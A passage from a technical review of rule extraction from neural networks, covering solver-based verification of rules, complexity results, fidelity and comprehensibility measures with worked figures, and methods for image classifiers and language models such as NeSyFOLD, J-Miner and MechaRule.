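If Marabou finds a counterexample or runs out of time, Prophecy tries again with the layer's activations fixed to those of a single example, and finally with the inputs fixed as well. The last attempt always succeeds because it covers only one input, whose answer is already known. Users may therefore want to check at which stage Prophecy proved a rule.

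Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a network for handwritten digits that ends in layers of 32 and 10 units. Marabou took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5 that applied to 4,332 training images. The result is modest because the rule's 12 conditions already imply most of its conclusion. They concern the layer of 10 units, which has one unit per digit and so apparently holds the final scores. They require the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and cap the score for every other digit except 9 below that value, so the solver only had to prove that 5 also outscores 9.

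A rule for the digit 2, based on which of the 32 units are on or off, was harder to check. After 20 minutes, Marabou had ruled out six of the nine other digits but had run out of time on the other three.

Rules about a middle layer can also make other proofs easier. To prove that condition A on the inputs guarantees output B, one can look for a rule about a middle layer that guarantees B, and then prove that A guarantees the rule's conditions. The second proof involves only the network up to that layer.

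### Provably sufficient reasons for one decision

A solver can also turn a single decision into a valid rule by finding a sufficient reason, which is a set of features whose values in that case guarantee the network's answer whatever values the other features take. A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee, so no condition can be dropped to make the rule more general.

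*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to find such a rule. The search drops conditions one at a time, as it did for the five-input example unit, but a solver checks each shortened rule, so the search also works for networks with hidden layers.

One example uses a small network with three inputs, set to 0, 1 and 1. The network gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46. If the last two inputs stay at 1 and the first varies between 0 and 1, interval propagation gives a range of 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. Class 2 always scores higher, so the values of the last two inputs are a sufficient reason for the class 2 prediction.

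The search needs one solver call per feature, or 3,072 calls for a small colour picture if each colour value counts as a feature. Bassan and colleagues make the calls faster by merging hidden units that behave alike. The smaller network outputs a range guaranteed to contain the original network's output, so any reason that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. The converse does not hold, so the method enlarges the network step by step, and the reason shrinks until it is minimal for the original network as well. In their experiments, methods that rely on sampling or other heuristics mostly failed to produce sufficient reasons.

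For large networks, these guarantees usually hold only while the other features stay within a small distance of their original values. The rule then applies only near the original case, and it may fail for a case that shares the fixed features but differs more in the rest.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reduces the computation needed by using a network that processes each input in a separate small subnetwork and adds up the results. The number of solver calls then grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. For other networks, according to the paper, solver calls "do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models".

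### How hard the check is in principle

Wurm (2025) proves in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that checking whether a rule holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. This applies to rules about ranges of inputs, oblique rules and M-of-N rules.

The class co-NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If a rule is false, a counterexample is such a proof, but if it is true, there may be no short proof. Checking a rule is co-NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other question in the class. Most researchers think that no such method exists, because it would imply that P equals NP.

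Wurm's proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula such as "(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)". For each formula, Wurm constructs a ReLU network whose output can reach 1 if and only if the formula can be satisfied. The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, then the output is below 1" is therefore valid exactly when the formula cannot be satisfied.

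For the simple formula "a and not a", the network calculates 2a − 1 and 1 − 2a, limits each to the range 0 to 1, adds the results and subtracts 1. At least one of the two limited values is always 0, so the output never reaches 1 and the rule is valid. The rule is very simple, so the difficulty of checking it comes from the network.

Gallant and Thrun tried to verify extracted rules before Wurm, who believes that nobody had. The result for conjunctive rules also has a precedent in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, where Barceló, Monet and colleagues proved that checking a sufficient reason is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks with true-or-false inputs. These complexity results concern the worst case, and a solver may still handle most of the rules that come up in practice.

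How long the worst cases must take is less clear than it was. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some constant above 0. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted this with an algorithm whose exponent grows only in proportion to

n · log log n / √(log n)

Wurm's network has one input per variable, so the hypothesis implied that checking a rule on a network with n inputs takes exponential time in the worst case. That claim has now lost its support. It may still be true, because the failure of a hypothesis does not make its consequences false, as Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Wurm's result is unaffected because it does not depend on the hypothesis.

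The new algorithm doesn't make rule checking any faster either. It solves 3-SAT and closely related problems, and translating another problem into that form can add so many variables that the advantage disappears. Szeider also calculates, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

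### Whether the rules fit together

Wurm also defines two properties that depend only on the rules. A set of rules is consistent if some network could obey all of them, and exhaustive if they allow at most one output for each input. The rules "if x ≤ 0, the output is 0" and "if x ≥ 0, the output is 0" are consistent and exhaustive. The first rule alone is not exhaustive, because both a ReLU unit and a unit that always outputs 0 obey it. The rules "if x ≤ 0, the output is 0" and "if x is between −1 and 1, the output is 1" are inconsistent, because they require different outputs at x = 0.

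Wurm shows that checking consistency and checking exhaustiveness are both co-NP-hard if a rule may combine its conditions freely with "and" and "or". Consistency is much easier to check for conjunctive rules that each predict one class. Such rules conflict only if two of them predict different classes and some input satisfies both, so a program can check every pair. Exhaustiveness remains hard even for these rules, because they may miss only a single input, which comparing pairs would not reveal. The rules for the five-input example unit are consistent and exhaustive, since each of the 32 possible combinations of input values satisfies either a rule for y = 1 or a rule for y = 0, but never both.

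Wurm also proves that no finite set of such rules can be exhaustive for the numerical output of a ReLU network unless that output is constant. The rules can only limit the output to certain values throughout a region. A slightly different network can therefore obey the same rules by giving, at each point in the region, the output the original gives at a nearby point. The proof relies on outputs changing continuously, so it doesn't apply to rules that predict a class.

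### Why decision trees are easier to check

Checking a rule is easy for a decision tree. A program follows every branch that is compatible with the rule's conditions, and the rule is valid if all the leaves it reaches have the predicted class. The time this takes is proportional to the size of the tree. The tree's own rules are also consistent and exhaustive, because each input reaches exactly one leaf. But Barceló and colleagues show that finding the shortest sufficient reason for a decision is NP-complete for trees, though it is quick for a single threshold unit.

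A set of rules can be harder to analyze than a decision tree. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, by Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, examines nine questions that a user might ask about a classifier, such as whether a feature is irrelevant to a class or how many inputs belong to it. Fast algorithms can answer all nine for decision trees. Unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can answer any of them for neural networks or for plain sets of conjunctive rules for one class. Translating a network into such a set may help a reader, but it doesn't make these questions easier for a computer. An auditor who wants to answer them has good reason to extract a tree instead, although the tree's answers apply to the network only where the two agree.

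## Measuring how good a rule set is

Most published rule sets come without proofs that their individual rules are valid, so readers have to judge them by averages over test cases. Andrews and colleagues named four measures of quality in 1995: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Many papers add coverage. Zhou gives formulas for fidelity and accuracy. In the table, N(x) is the network's answer to an input x, R(x) is the rules' answer, h(x) is the correct answer, and P is the share of test inputs.

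| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 1 − P(R(x) ≠ N(x)) | How often the rules agree with the network |
| Accuracy | 1 − P(R(x) ≠ h(x)) | How often the rules are right |
| Coverage | covered inputs / all inputs | How often at least one rule applies |
| Consistency | average of P(R_i(x) = R_j(x)) over all pairs of rule sets | How often rules from separately trained networks agree |
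| Comprehensibility | none; most papers count rules and conditions | How easily a person can understand the rules |

Papers name and define these measures differently. El Mekkaoui and colleagues call coverage "completeness", while *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) mentions "completeness" as another word for fidelity. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as the average error in imitating the model, so lower is better.

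Fidelity also depends on how researchers treat inputs that no rule covers. For Craven's five-input unit, the rule "if x1 and x2 and not x5, then y = 1" covers 4 of the 32 possible inputs and matches the unit on all of them, so its coverage is 12.5% and its fidelity on covered inputs is 100%. With a default answer of 0 for all other inputs, coverage rises to 100% and fidelity falls to 87.5%.

Zhou calls rules consistent if different training sessions produce rules that classify the test examples the same way, and the formula in the table measures how closely they agree. Wurm uses the word differently, for rules that don't contradict one another. Differences between the trained networks can also lower consistency. If two networks disagree on 10% of cases and each rule set has a fidelity of 98%, the rule sets must disagree on at least 6%. Running the extractor several times on the same network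 shows how much of the variation comes from the extractor.

### Fidelity on the example unit

The five-input unit outputs 1 on 8 of its 32 possible input combinations. The table compares four rule sets for it, assuming that all combinations are equally common and that the answer is 0 when no rule applies.

| Rule set | Fidelity | Fidelity where the unit outputs 1 | Fidelity where it outputs 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
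| Always 0 | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| "If x1, then 1" | 75% | 100% | 67% |
| The correct rules without "x1 and x3 and not x5" | 93.75% | 75% | 100% |
| All three correct rules | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first rule set gives no information about when the unit outputs 1, yet it agrees with the unit on 75% of inputs. A fidelity figure therefore needs a baseline, such as the score of the best constant answer. The constant answer disagrees with the unit on eight inputs and the incomplete set disagrees on two, which is 75% fewer. The rule "If x1, then 1" disagrees as often as the constant answer. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) also compares a surrogate's errors with those of a reference predictor.

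The first two rule sets have the same fidelity but opposite faults, which are visible only in the separate figures for each class. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes this breakdown by class for data in which one class is rare. Researchers can group the cases by their true class or by the network's answer. To study the network, they should use its answer, because the question is whether the rules find the cases that the network puts in each class.

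The choice of test inputs matters just as much. The incomplete set fails only when x1 is true and x2 is false, so on data where x1 is never true without x2, its fidelity is 100% and testing cannot reveal the missing rule. The inputs also change the "always 0" baseline, which scores 95% if x1 is true in only 10% of cases and the other inputs are still evenly split. That is more than the incomplete set scored on evenly distributed inputs.

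The same thing happens with real data. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network on data from the middle 80% of incomes to predict Californian house prices, then trained a linear model to imitate the network. The linear model reproduced about 65% of the variation in the network's predictions for these incomes, but only 29% for the lowest tenth of incomes. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* found a similar problem with surrogates that explain single decisions. They imitated the model less well near the case being explained than across the wider neighbourhood, where most of the test points lay.

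### Agreement on the network's mistakes

If a network is right on 95% of cases, a rule set that is always right has a fidelity of 95%, although it reproduces none of the network's mistakes, which are often what an auditor is looking for. The promoter rules from 1993 come close to this, agreeing with the network on 99% of cases overall but on 10% of its mistakes.

Few papers report this figure, but for two classes one can calculate it from numbers they often do report. Where the network is right, agreeing with it and being right are the same thing, so these cases add equally to fidelity and accuracy. Where the network is wrong, rules that agree with it are wrong and rules that disagree are right. If e is the network's error rate and q is the fidelity on its mistakes, then

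fidelity − accuracy = e·q − e·(1 − q)

and therefore

q = 1/2 + (fidelity − accuracy) / (2e)

In *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022) trained decision trees to imitate networks on 25 two-class data sets. The first three columns of numbers come from their results, and the last is calculated with the formula.

| Data set | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Fidelity on the network's mistakes |
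|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 76.5% | 74.8% | 88.6% | 79% |
| Voting | 86.0% | 86.2% | 91.0% | 67% |
| Sonar | 84.1% | 71.7% | 71.5% | 49% |
| Noughts and crosses | 98.1% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 47% |
| Average of all 25 | 80.6% | 77.9% | 88.3% | 77% |

On noughts and crosses, the tree has a fidelity of over 91% but reproduces fewer than half of the network's mistakes, so it would help little in explaining why the network makes them.

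Such figures can be very uncertain, because good networks make few mistakes. A network with 95% accuracy on 200 test cases makes only ten mistakes. If the rules agree with the network on five of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. Extra queries to the network don't help, because someone has to supply the correct answers to identify its mistakes. Papers should report the number of mistakes along with the percentage.

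### When fidelity and accuracy conflict

Zhou calls the conflict between fidelity and accuracy the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. When the network makes a mistake, rules can either match its answer or give the correct one, but not both. With more than two classes, they can also do neither by giving a different wrong answer. Rules with perfect fidelity, such as the complete rule lists of Lal and Mithal, have exactly the network's accuracy.

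Zhou's main evidence is an earlier experiment by Zhou, Jiang and Chen (2003), who extracted rules from ensembles, which are groups of networks that decide together. One configuration of their method produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and another produced the reverse. Some of the rules predicted better than the ensembles. Zhou cites five other studies in which extracted rules were more accurate than the network, and points out that raising the fidelity of such rules to 100% would make them less accurate.

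Zhou concludes that researchers should drop fidelity as a measure if the rules will replace the network, and drop accuracy if the rules are meant to explain it. Zhou considers an accurate, readable model the main goal, because a network is worth using only if it predicts better than the alternatives.

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent*, agrees and extends the argument to networks that control something, such as a car. Fidelity can then be measured on at least two sets of situations: those that arise when the network drives and those that arise when the extracted model drives. In one experiment, large decision trees agreed with the driving network on over 99.9% of unseen test cases, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. A single action that differs from the network's can take the car into situations that the test data don't contain.

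For other kinds of model, too, agreement with the original model can differ from accuracy on real data. On medical insurance costs, Eshbaugh's linear model reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but explained only 67% of the variation in the real costs, less than the network (87%) or a linear model trained directly on the data (78%). Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, simplified an equation for predicting credit default by keeping only the direction of each feature's effect. The new version identified defaulters as well as the old one (0.381 against 0.380 on a standard score), although it ranked about one in eight pairs of customers in the opposite order.

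Zhou is right that the purpose should decide which measure to maximise. But fidelity and accuracy conflict only on the network's mistakes, so they can't differ by more than the network's error rate. If the network is right on 98% of cases, they differ by at most two percentage points, and most improvements to the rules will raise both. Accuracy is also useful to someone who wants to understand the network, because they need it to calculate the fidelity on mistakes with the formula above.

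### Fidelity in each region

Average fidelity can combine regions where the rules follow the network almost perfectly with regions where they do little better than guessing. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) therefore measures fidelity separately for the inputs each rule covers. Johansson and colleagues do the same for each leaf of a tree and add an interval showing how certain the estimate is.

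The obvious estimate of a leaf's fidelity is the share of its training cases for which the network gave the leaf's answer. If the leaf's answer is "yes" and the network answered "yes" in 19 of 20 cases, the estimate is 95%. It tends to be too high because the tree learner chose its splits to fit those cases. Across the 25 data sets, such estimates exceeded the fidelity on test cases by an average of six percentage points, and by 19 on the sonar data.

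To correct this, Johansson and colleagues train the network and the tree on two thirds of the training data and keep the rest for calibration. Venn-Abers prediction then merges leaves into groups where necessary so that a higher score from the tree never goes with a lower share of "yes" answers. It adds each new case to its group and calculates the share of "yes" answers twice, once as if the network had answered "no" for that case and once as if it had answered "yes". These two shares are the ends of the interval. With 19 "yes" answers among 20 calibration cases, they are 19/21 and 20/21, or 90.5% and 95.2%. With only four calibration cases, all "yes", the interval runs from 80% to 100%.

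Calibration reduced the average gap between estimated and actual fidelity from 0.064 to 0.018. Johansson and colleagues write that the gap shrank on all but two data sets, but their table shows three exceptions, all with fidelity of about 95% or more before calibration. Fidelity itself hardly changed (88.2% against 88.3%), since the aim was to estimate it better.

They also applied the method to a network with 91,456 parameters that predicts whether a molecule blocks an enzyme involved in breaking down drugs. Three of the resulting rules show how much fidelity can vary within one tree:

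- If LogP, a measure of solubility, is at most 1.2, the network predicts no blocking (fidelity 96.1% to 100%).
- If LogP is above 4.1 and four further conditions hold, it predicts blocking (92.9% to 99.5%).
- If LogP is above 2.5 and between 47% and 56% of the carbon atoms have a certain type of bonding, the tree has no clear answer (45.1% to 65.6%).

A chemist can compare the first two rules with existing knowledge and should ignore the third. But Johansson and colleagues overstate the result when they say that a user would know exactly how well the tree approximates the network "for every instance". The interval describes an average over similar cases from the same source and can't identify the exceptions. The calibrated trees also describe slightly less accurate networks, because those networks had less training data. Calibrating on new cases would avoid this loss, and those cases need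 no correct answers because the network labels them.

### Why counting conditions is not enough

Most papers measure comprehensibility by counting the rules and the conditions per rule. These counts depend heavily on notation. The example unit's behaviour can be written as one M-of-N rule with four conditions, as three conjunctive rules with nine conditions in total, or as a tree with six splits whose seven paths list 23 conditions. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) had to define a "decision" in the same way for trees and rule sets before it could compare them.

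The counts also depend on the model that the rules describe. In *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles*, the simplest rule sets had the highest fidelity on almost all of the 25 data sets. They came from combinations of single-split trees, which are probably easier to describe than neural networks.

User studies give more direct evidence. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) asked inexperienced users to answer questions about credit scoring with decision tables, trees, conjunctive rules or oblique rules, and measured their accuracy, response time and confidence. Users answered most accurately with decision tables, which list the outcome for each combination of conditions, and also preferred them. Rules can be converted into tables after extraction, as Mues, Huysmans and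 colleagues (2004) did with rules from a neural network in *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which kinds of complexity slow readers down. They recruited 900 people online for six experiments and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take too long over an answer. Participants used handwritten rule sets about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They predicted a recommendation, checked one, or decided whether a change in the situation would affect it. The table shows the estimated effect of complexity on how long people took to answer correctly.

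| Change to the rule set | Medical questions | Food questions |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more term in each conclusion | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more new concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Writing concepts out in the rules instead of defining them separately | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |
| One more repetition of each condition | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |

The effect of repetition was not statistically significant. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed. Participants took longer to answer questions about a changed situation than to make predictions, and they made more errors.

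When an extractor keeps hidden units in its rules, each unit is a new concept for the reader, and people in the study were slower when they had to look up a definition. The study doesn't show that substitution is always better, because its largest rule sets had ten lines, while substitution can produce thousands.

Layout affects how quickly people can read a rule set, even when the rules stay the same. In an experiment with 338 participants, *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) found that they read rules much faster when each feature had its own column. Drawing the conditions as graphics helped moderately, and neither change reduced accuracy.

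People's preferences are a poor guide to what they understand. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023), participants predicted a simulated car's actions better with a decision tree or a short program than with a text, but they rated the text as more usable. Preferences also vary by profession. Lumadjeng and colleagues compared an equation, an if-then rule and two point-based scoring schemes. The 14 respondents from finance chose the if-then rule in 57% of cases and a points scheme in 29%, while the 20 AI researchers chose the if-then rule in 18% and a points scheme in 72%. For every format, respondents gave correct answers to a simple comprehension question 92% to 100% of the time.

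*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether higher fidelity helps people understand a model, using 200 participants and heatmaps instead of rules. Each heatmap highlighted the part of a curve on which a simulated AI had supposedly based its decision, and between 55% and 100% of the highlighted area was correct. After 20 practice rounds, participants predicted 20 of the AI's decisions, where guessing would get 50% right.

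| Correct share of the heatmap | Average share of decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, but at 70% and below people did little better than guessing. Even with perfect heatmaps, many participants stayed near 50%, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. These percentages can't be read as fidelity levels for rules, but the results are a good reason to test understanding directly, by asking people both to predict the network's answers and to explain them.

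### Checklist for a published result

- Does "fidelity" mean agreement with the network, or with the true answers?
- Where did the test inputs come from, and did the researchers keep them separate from the cases they used for extraction and for choosing settings?
- What would the best constant answer score on the same inputs?
- What is the fidelity for each class, and for each important rule?
- How many mistakes did the network make, and on how many do the rules agree with it?
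- How many inputs do the rules leave uncovered, and what answer do those inputs get?
- How much do the rules change between extraction runs on one network, and between retrained networks?
- If the rules are to replace the network, are they more accurate than a readable model trained directly on the data?
- Does the paper print a complete rule set, and does its count include every condition?
- Has anyone from the intended audience used the rules to predict the network's answers?

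## Extracting rules from image and language models

A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Even if the rule "if the red value of pixel 31,207 is above 140, then bedroom" held for a whole collection of photographs, a reader would learn nothing from it, and it could fail if the camera moved slightly. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Rules about single tokens are readable but miss too much context, since "good" appears in both "a good film" and "not a good film".

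Current methods therefore write their conditions over features that the network has learned. In image classifiers, these are usually the filters of a convolutional network. Other methods use the activations of single units, which often have mixed meanings because networks represent more concepts than they have units (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*). A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these meanings. It is an extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary (*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, 2026). Whichever kind of feature a rule uses, someone has to work out what the feature stands for and label it.

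### NeSyFOLD: rules over image filters

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, replace all the layers after an image classifier's last convolutional layer with rules. The method has four steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and record how strongly each filter in that layer responds to each image.
2. Convert each response to true or false. A filter counts as on if its response exceeds 0.6 times its average plus 0.7 times its standard deviation. With an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, the threshold is 9.5.
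3. Pass the resulting table to a rule learner called FOLD-SE-M. It adds conditions to a rule until the rule covers many images of one class and few others, and then learns exceptions for the images it covers wrongly. The standard illustration is "if X is a bird and not a penguin, then X flies".
4. Label each filter that appears in the rules. The program takes the ten images to which the filter responds most strongly, keeps only the areas where it responds, and uses human annotations of every pixel to find out which objects fill those areas. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, the label might be "cabinets, door".

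The rules run in order, and the first one that matches an image decides its class. A rule's prediction therefore holds only for images that no earlier rule matched.

The experiments used photographs of rooms and roads, with 5,000 images per class, and German traffic signs. The table shows the version of NeSyFOLD that produced the shortest rules. This version uses extra training to concentrate each class on a few filters. The table also shows the best version from a follow-up by Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*. "Size" is the total number of conditions.

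| Classes | Network accuracy | 2024 rules: accuracy | Fidelity | Size | 2025 rules: accuracy | Fidelity | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 97% | 92% | 93% | 12 | 98% | 98% | 5 |
| The same and kitchen | 94% | 86% | 87% | 16 | 95% | 95% | 7 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 96% | 91% | 92% | 7 | 97% | 97% | 7 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 89% | 78% | 82% | 23 | 89% | 89% | 18 |
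| Five rooms | 85% | 67% | 70% | 30 | 75% | 75% | 8 |
| Ten rooms | 70% | 44% | 49% | 65 | 61% | 63% | 29 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 85% | 85% | 99 | 95% | 95% | 43 |

An earlier system, ERIC, used 211 conditions on average, compared with 36 for the 2024 rules in the table and 120 for NeSyFOLD without the extra training. On the five data sets that both systems cover, NeSyFOLD without the extra training has an average fidelity of 73%, against 70% for ERIC. NeSyFOLD's overall average is higher, at 78%, because it includes two of the easier data sets, which ERIC's average leaves out.

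The 2024 rules do badly on ten rooms because switching filters to on or off discards information that the network uses. The 2025 version reduces this loss by assigning 5 or 20 filters to each class before training and penalising the network unless those filters are near 1 for that class and the others are near 0. Assigning the filters at random worked best. This method gives much better results, but it also makes each filter close to a detector for its class. A rule like "if filter 145 is on, then bathroom" then explains little about how the network recognises bathrooms, because most of the recognition happens in the convolutional layers, which the rules don't describe.

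One network in the follow-up was trained with the penalty alone and never learned to classify images. Its answers were right only 26% of the time on average, yet the rules extracted from it were right 79% of the time and had a fidelity of 24%. Rules that imitated such a network could not be so accurate, so FOLD-SE-M must have learned from the true classes. At least in this version, NeSyFOLD therefore learns new rules for the task from the network's features, which means it is not quite a surrogate learner. The rules agree with the network mainly when both are right.

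Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, applied the method to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information between them. NeSyViT replaces the final layer with 128 units whose values are pushed towards 0 or 1 during training. On images of ten kinds of room, its rules reached 94% accuracy with 14 conditions, while an ordinary vision transformer reached 76%. The paper doesn't report fidelity, and the rules are part of a new classifier, so they can't explain the ordinary transformer's decisions.

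### What people have used Prophecy's rules for

Prophecy, a tool by Gopinath and colleagues, is a surrogate learner that finds rules over one layer's activations. Each rule covers the part of the network after that layer, and only for one property of the output, such as the predicted class.

Researchers have used such rules for several engineering tasks. AntidoteRT compares activations on clean and tampered inputs to detect attempts to trigger a hidden backdoor. NNrepair uses the rules to specify correct behaviour and adjusts the weights until the network follows them. Other researchers use the rules to judge whether a test set covers enough of the network's behaviour, or to predict at run time whether an answer is wrong.

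Using rules to flag a network's errors looks promising on handwritten digits. One rule with seven conditions covers 54 of the network's training errors and no correct answers. On test images, 80% of the cases it flags are errors, and the rule catches 30% of all errors.

Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions. CLIP correctly classified 98.1% of 5,173 pictures of cars and trucks. Prophecy used 263,168 activations in a middle layer to extract one rule for correct answers and one for mistakes. It extracted them in 81 seconds from 400 of CLIP's correct answers and its 97 mistakes. The rules made no false predictions on the training images, and Gopinath and colleagues think they show potential.

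The test results suggest otherwise. The published percentages imply that the test set contained 100 correct answers and 49 mistakes. The rule for correct answers applied to 69 of the 100 correct answers and 34 of the 49 mistakes, or 69% of each group, so it did not separate the two. The rule for mistakes applied to four of the mistakes and seven of the correct answers. With so many activations and only 348 training images, a tree can easily end up with conditions that separate the training images by chance.

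### Rules for attention features

Most language models are transformers, whose attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head gives that token and each earlier one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and combines information from them in those proportions. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each head in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, to obtain features, and then extracted rules for what activates them.

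They look for three types of rule:

- A skip-gram rule says that an earlier token and the current one together activate a feature. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
- An absence rule says that a token prevents this. "Montreal" followed by "speaks" suppresses "English".
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. One feature in the first layer tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

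The search for skip-gram rules relies on two scores, which come directly from the head's weights. Let d_k be the direction of a feature at the earlier token (the key), d_q that of a feature at the current token (the query), and u that of the output feature. Then

value score = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

attention score = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k

where the W's are the head's weight matrices. The value score measures how strongly the key promotes the output feature, and the attention score measures how strongly the query draws attention to the key. For one output feature, the key "If" has a value score of 0.139, and the query "then" gives it an attention score of 0.132. This single pair explains most of the feature's behaviour.

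GPT-2's input dictionary has 24,576 features, which allow about 604 million pairs. The program keeps the 100 keys with the highest value scores and the 100 best queries for each, leaving 10,000 pairs. It ranks these by the product of the two scores, or by how much each pair affects the output feature on a small training set. The final description covers one feature of one head and lists pairs, any one of which should activate the feature. This is a search-based method, although it ranks candidates without testing whether each is valid.

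Friedman and colleagues tested the rules on 100 features per head and found that about 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well. Ranking by effect captured more of the activations with fewer pairs but produced more false predictions. Features in later layers required longer lists and still had lower scores. Even the good scores are probably too high, because the active examples were those with the strongest activations and the inactive ones were random texts. The test therefore contained few near misses that could expose an overly general rule.

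Absence rules specify words that must not appear if a feature is to activate. For example, one feature normally activates when "://" precedes "com", as at the end of a web address. If "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. The skip-gram rule alone is therefore invalid, but a person who looks only at texts that activate the feature would never notice the exception. Between 5% and 25% of texts that match a skip-gram pattern also contain such a distractor. When the researchers added one to four copies of the distracting word to the start of a text, the activation fell further with each copy.

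The method also assumes that one feature at each token determines the attention, although a token pair's position in the text can matter too. It assumes that the feature that attracts attention also promotes the output, but these can be different features. Only the rules for the first layer refer directly to words. In later layers, the rules' conditions are features that themselves need to be described.

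### Rules from language models in 2026

*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from text classifiers, which here are language models trained further for one task, such as detecting spam or sarcasm. The method translates the model's internal state at each token into words from its vocabulary, so "worse" can be a condition in a rule even if the text never uses that word. J-Miner ranks these internal words by how much more often they occur with one of the classifier's answers than with the other, keeps the top few, and uses them to fit a rule to the answers. It is therefore a surrogate learner whose rules cover the whole classifier's decisions on one task.

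Across six two-class tasks, rules with one internal word agreed with the classifier on 76.7% of test cases on average. Rules with two words agreed on 81.1%, close to the 82.1% from searching all pairs, and rules with 16 words agreed on 88.8%. The best constant answer scores between 50.0% and 57.2%.

Gao and colleagues also compared internal words with words that appear in the text. On five of the tasks, one internal word reached 80.4%, while rules using 32 words from the text reached 74.6%. This is strong evidence for writing rules in terms of learned features.

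The 88.8% figure comes from a scorecard that adds up 16 weights, which is harder to read than an if-then rule. J-Miner can also produce "and/or" rules with up to five conditions. On 281 cases that the classifiers got wrong, the rules agreed with them only 66.2% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. When the researchers refitted the weights to the true answers, agreement on these mistakes was still 63.7%, so imitating the classifiers did very little to explain their errors.

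*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) instead examines when a single unit affects a model's answer. Its method, MechaRule, sets units to their average activation and checks whether the answer changes. It tests units in groups and searches within a group only if the group could contain an influential unit. In comparisons with exhaustive testing, this found 97.0% of the most influential units with about 2% of the computation. A rule learner then predicts the inputs on which each unit affects the answer, using conditions that a language model proposes, such as "the first number is divisible by 3".

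Disabling all the influential units together reversed at least 97.6% of the correct arithmetic answers that the researchers tested. Finding the units that matter seems to be much easier than stating in a short rule when they matter. Across six combinations of model and task, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, MechaRule found 1,749 influential units but good rules for only 399 of them. A rule counted as good if its predicted effects had a correlation of at least 0.70 with the actual effects on test cases.

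*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) uses a language model to write short Python programs that predict which tokens an attention head will attend to. Fewer than 1,000 programs reproduced the attention patterns of heads in three models, with a median overlap of up to 70% on simple stories. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. The programs describe which tokens a head attends to but not what information it takes from them.

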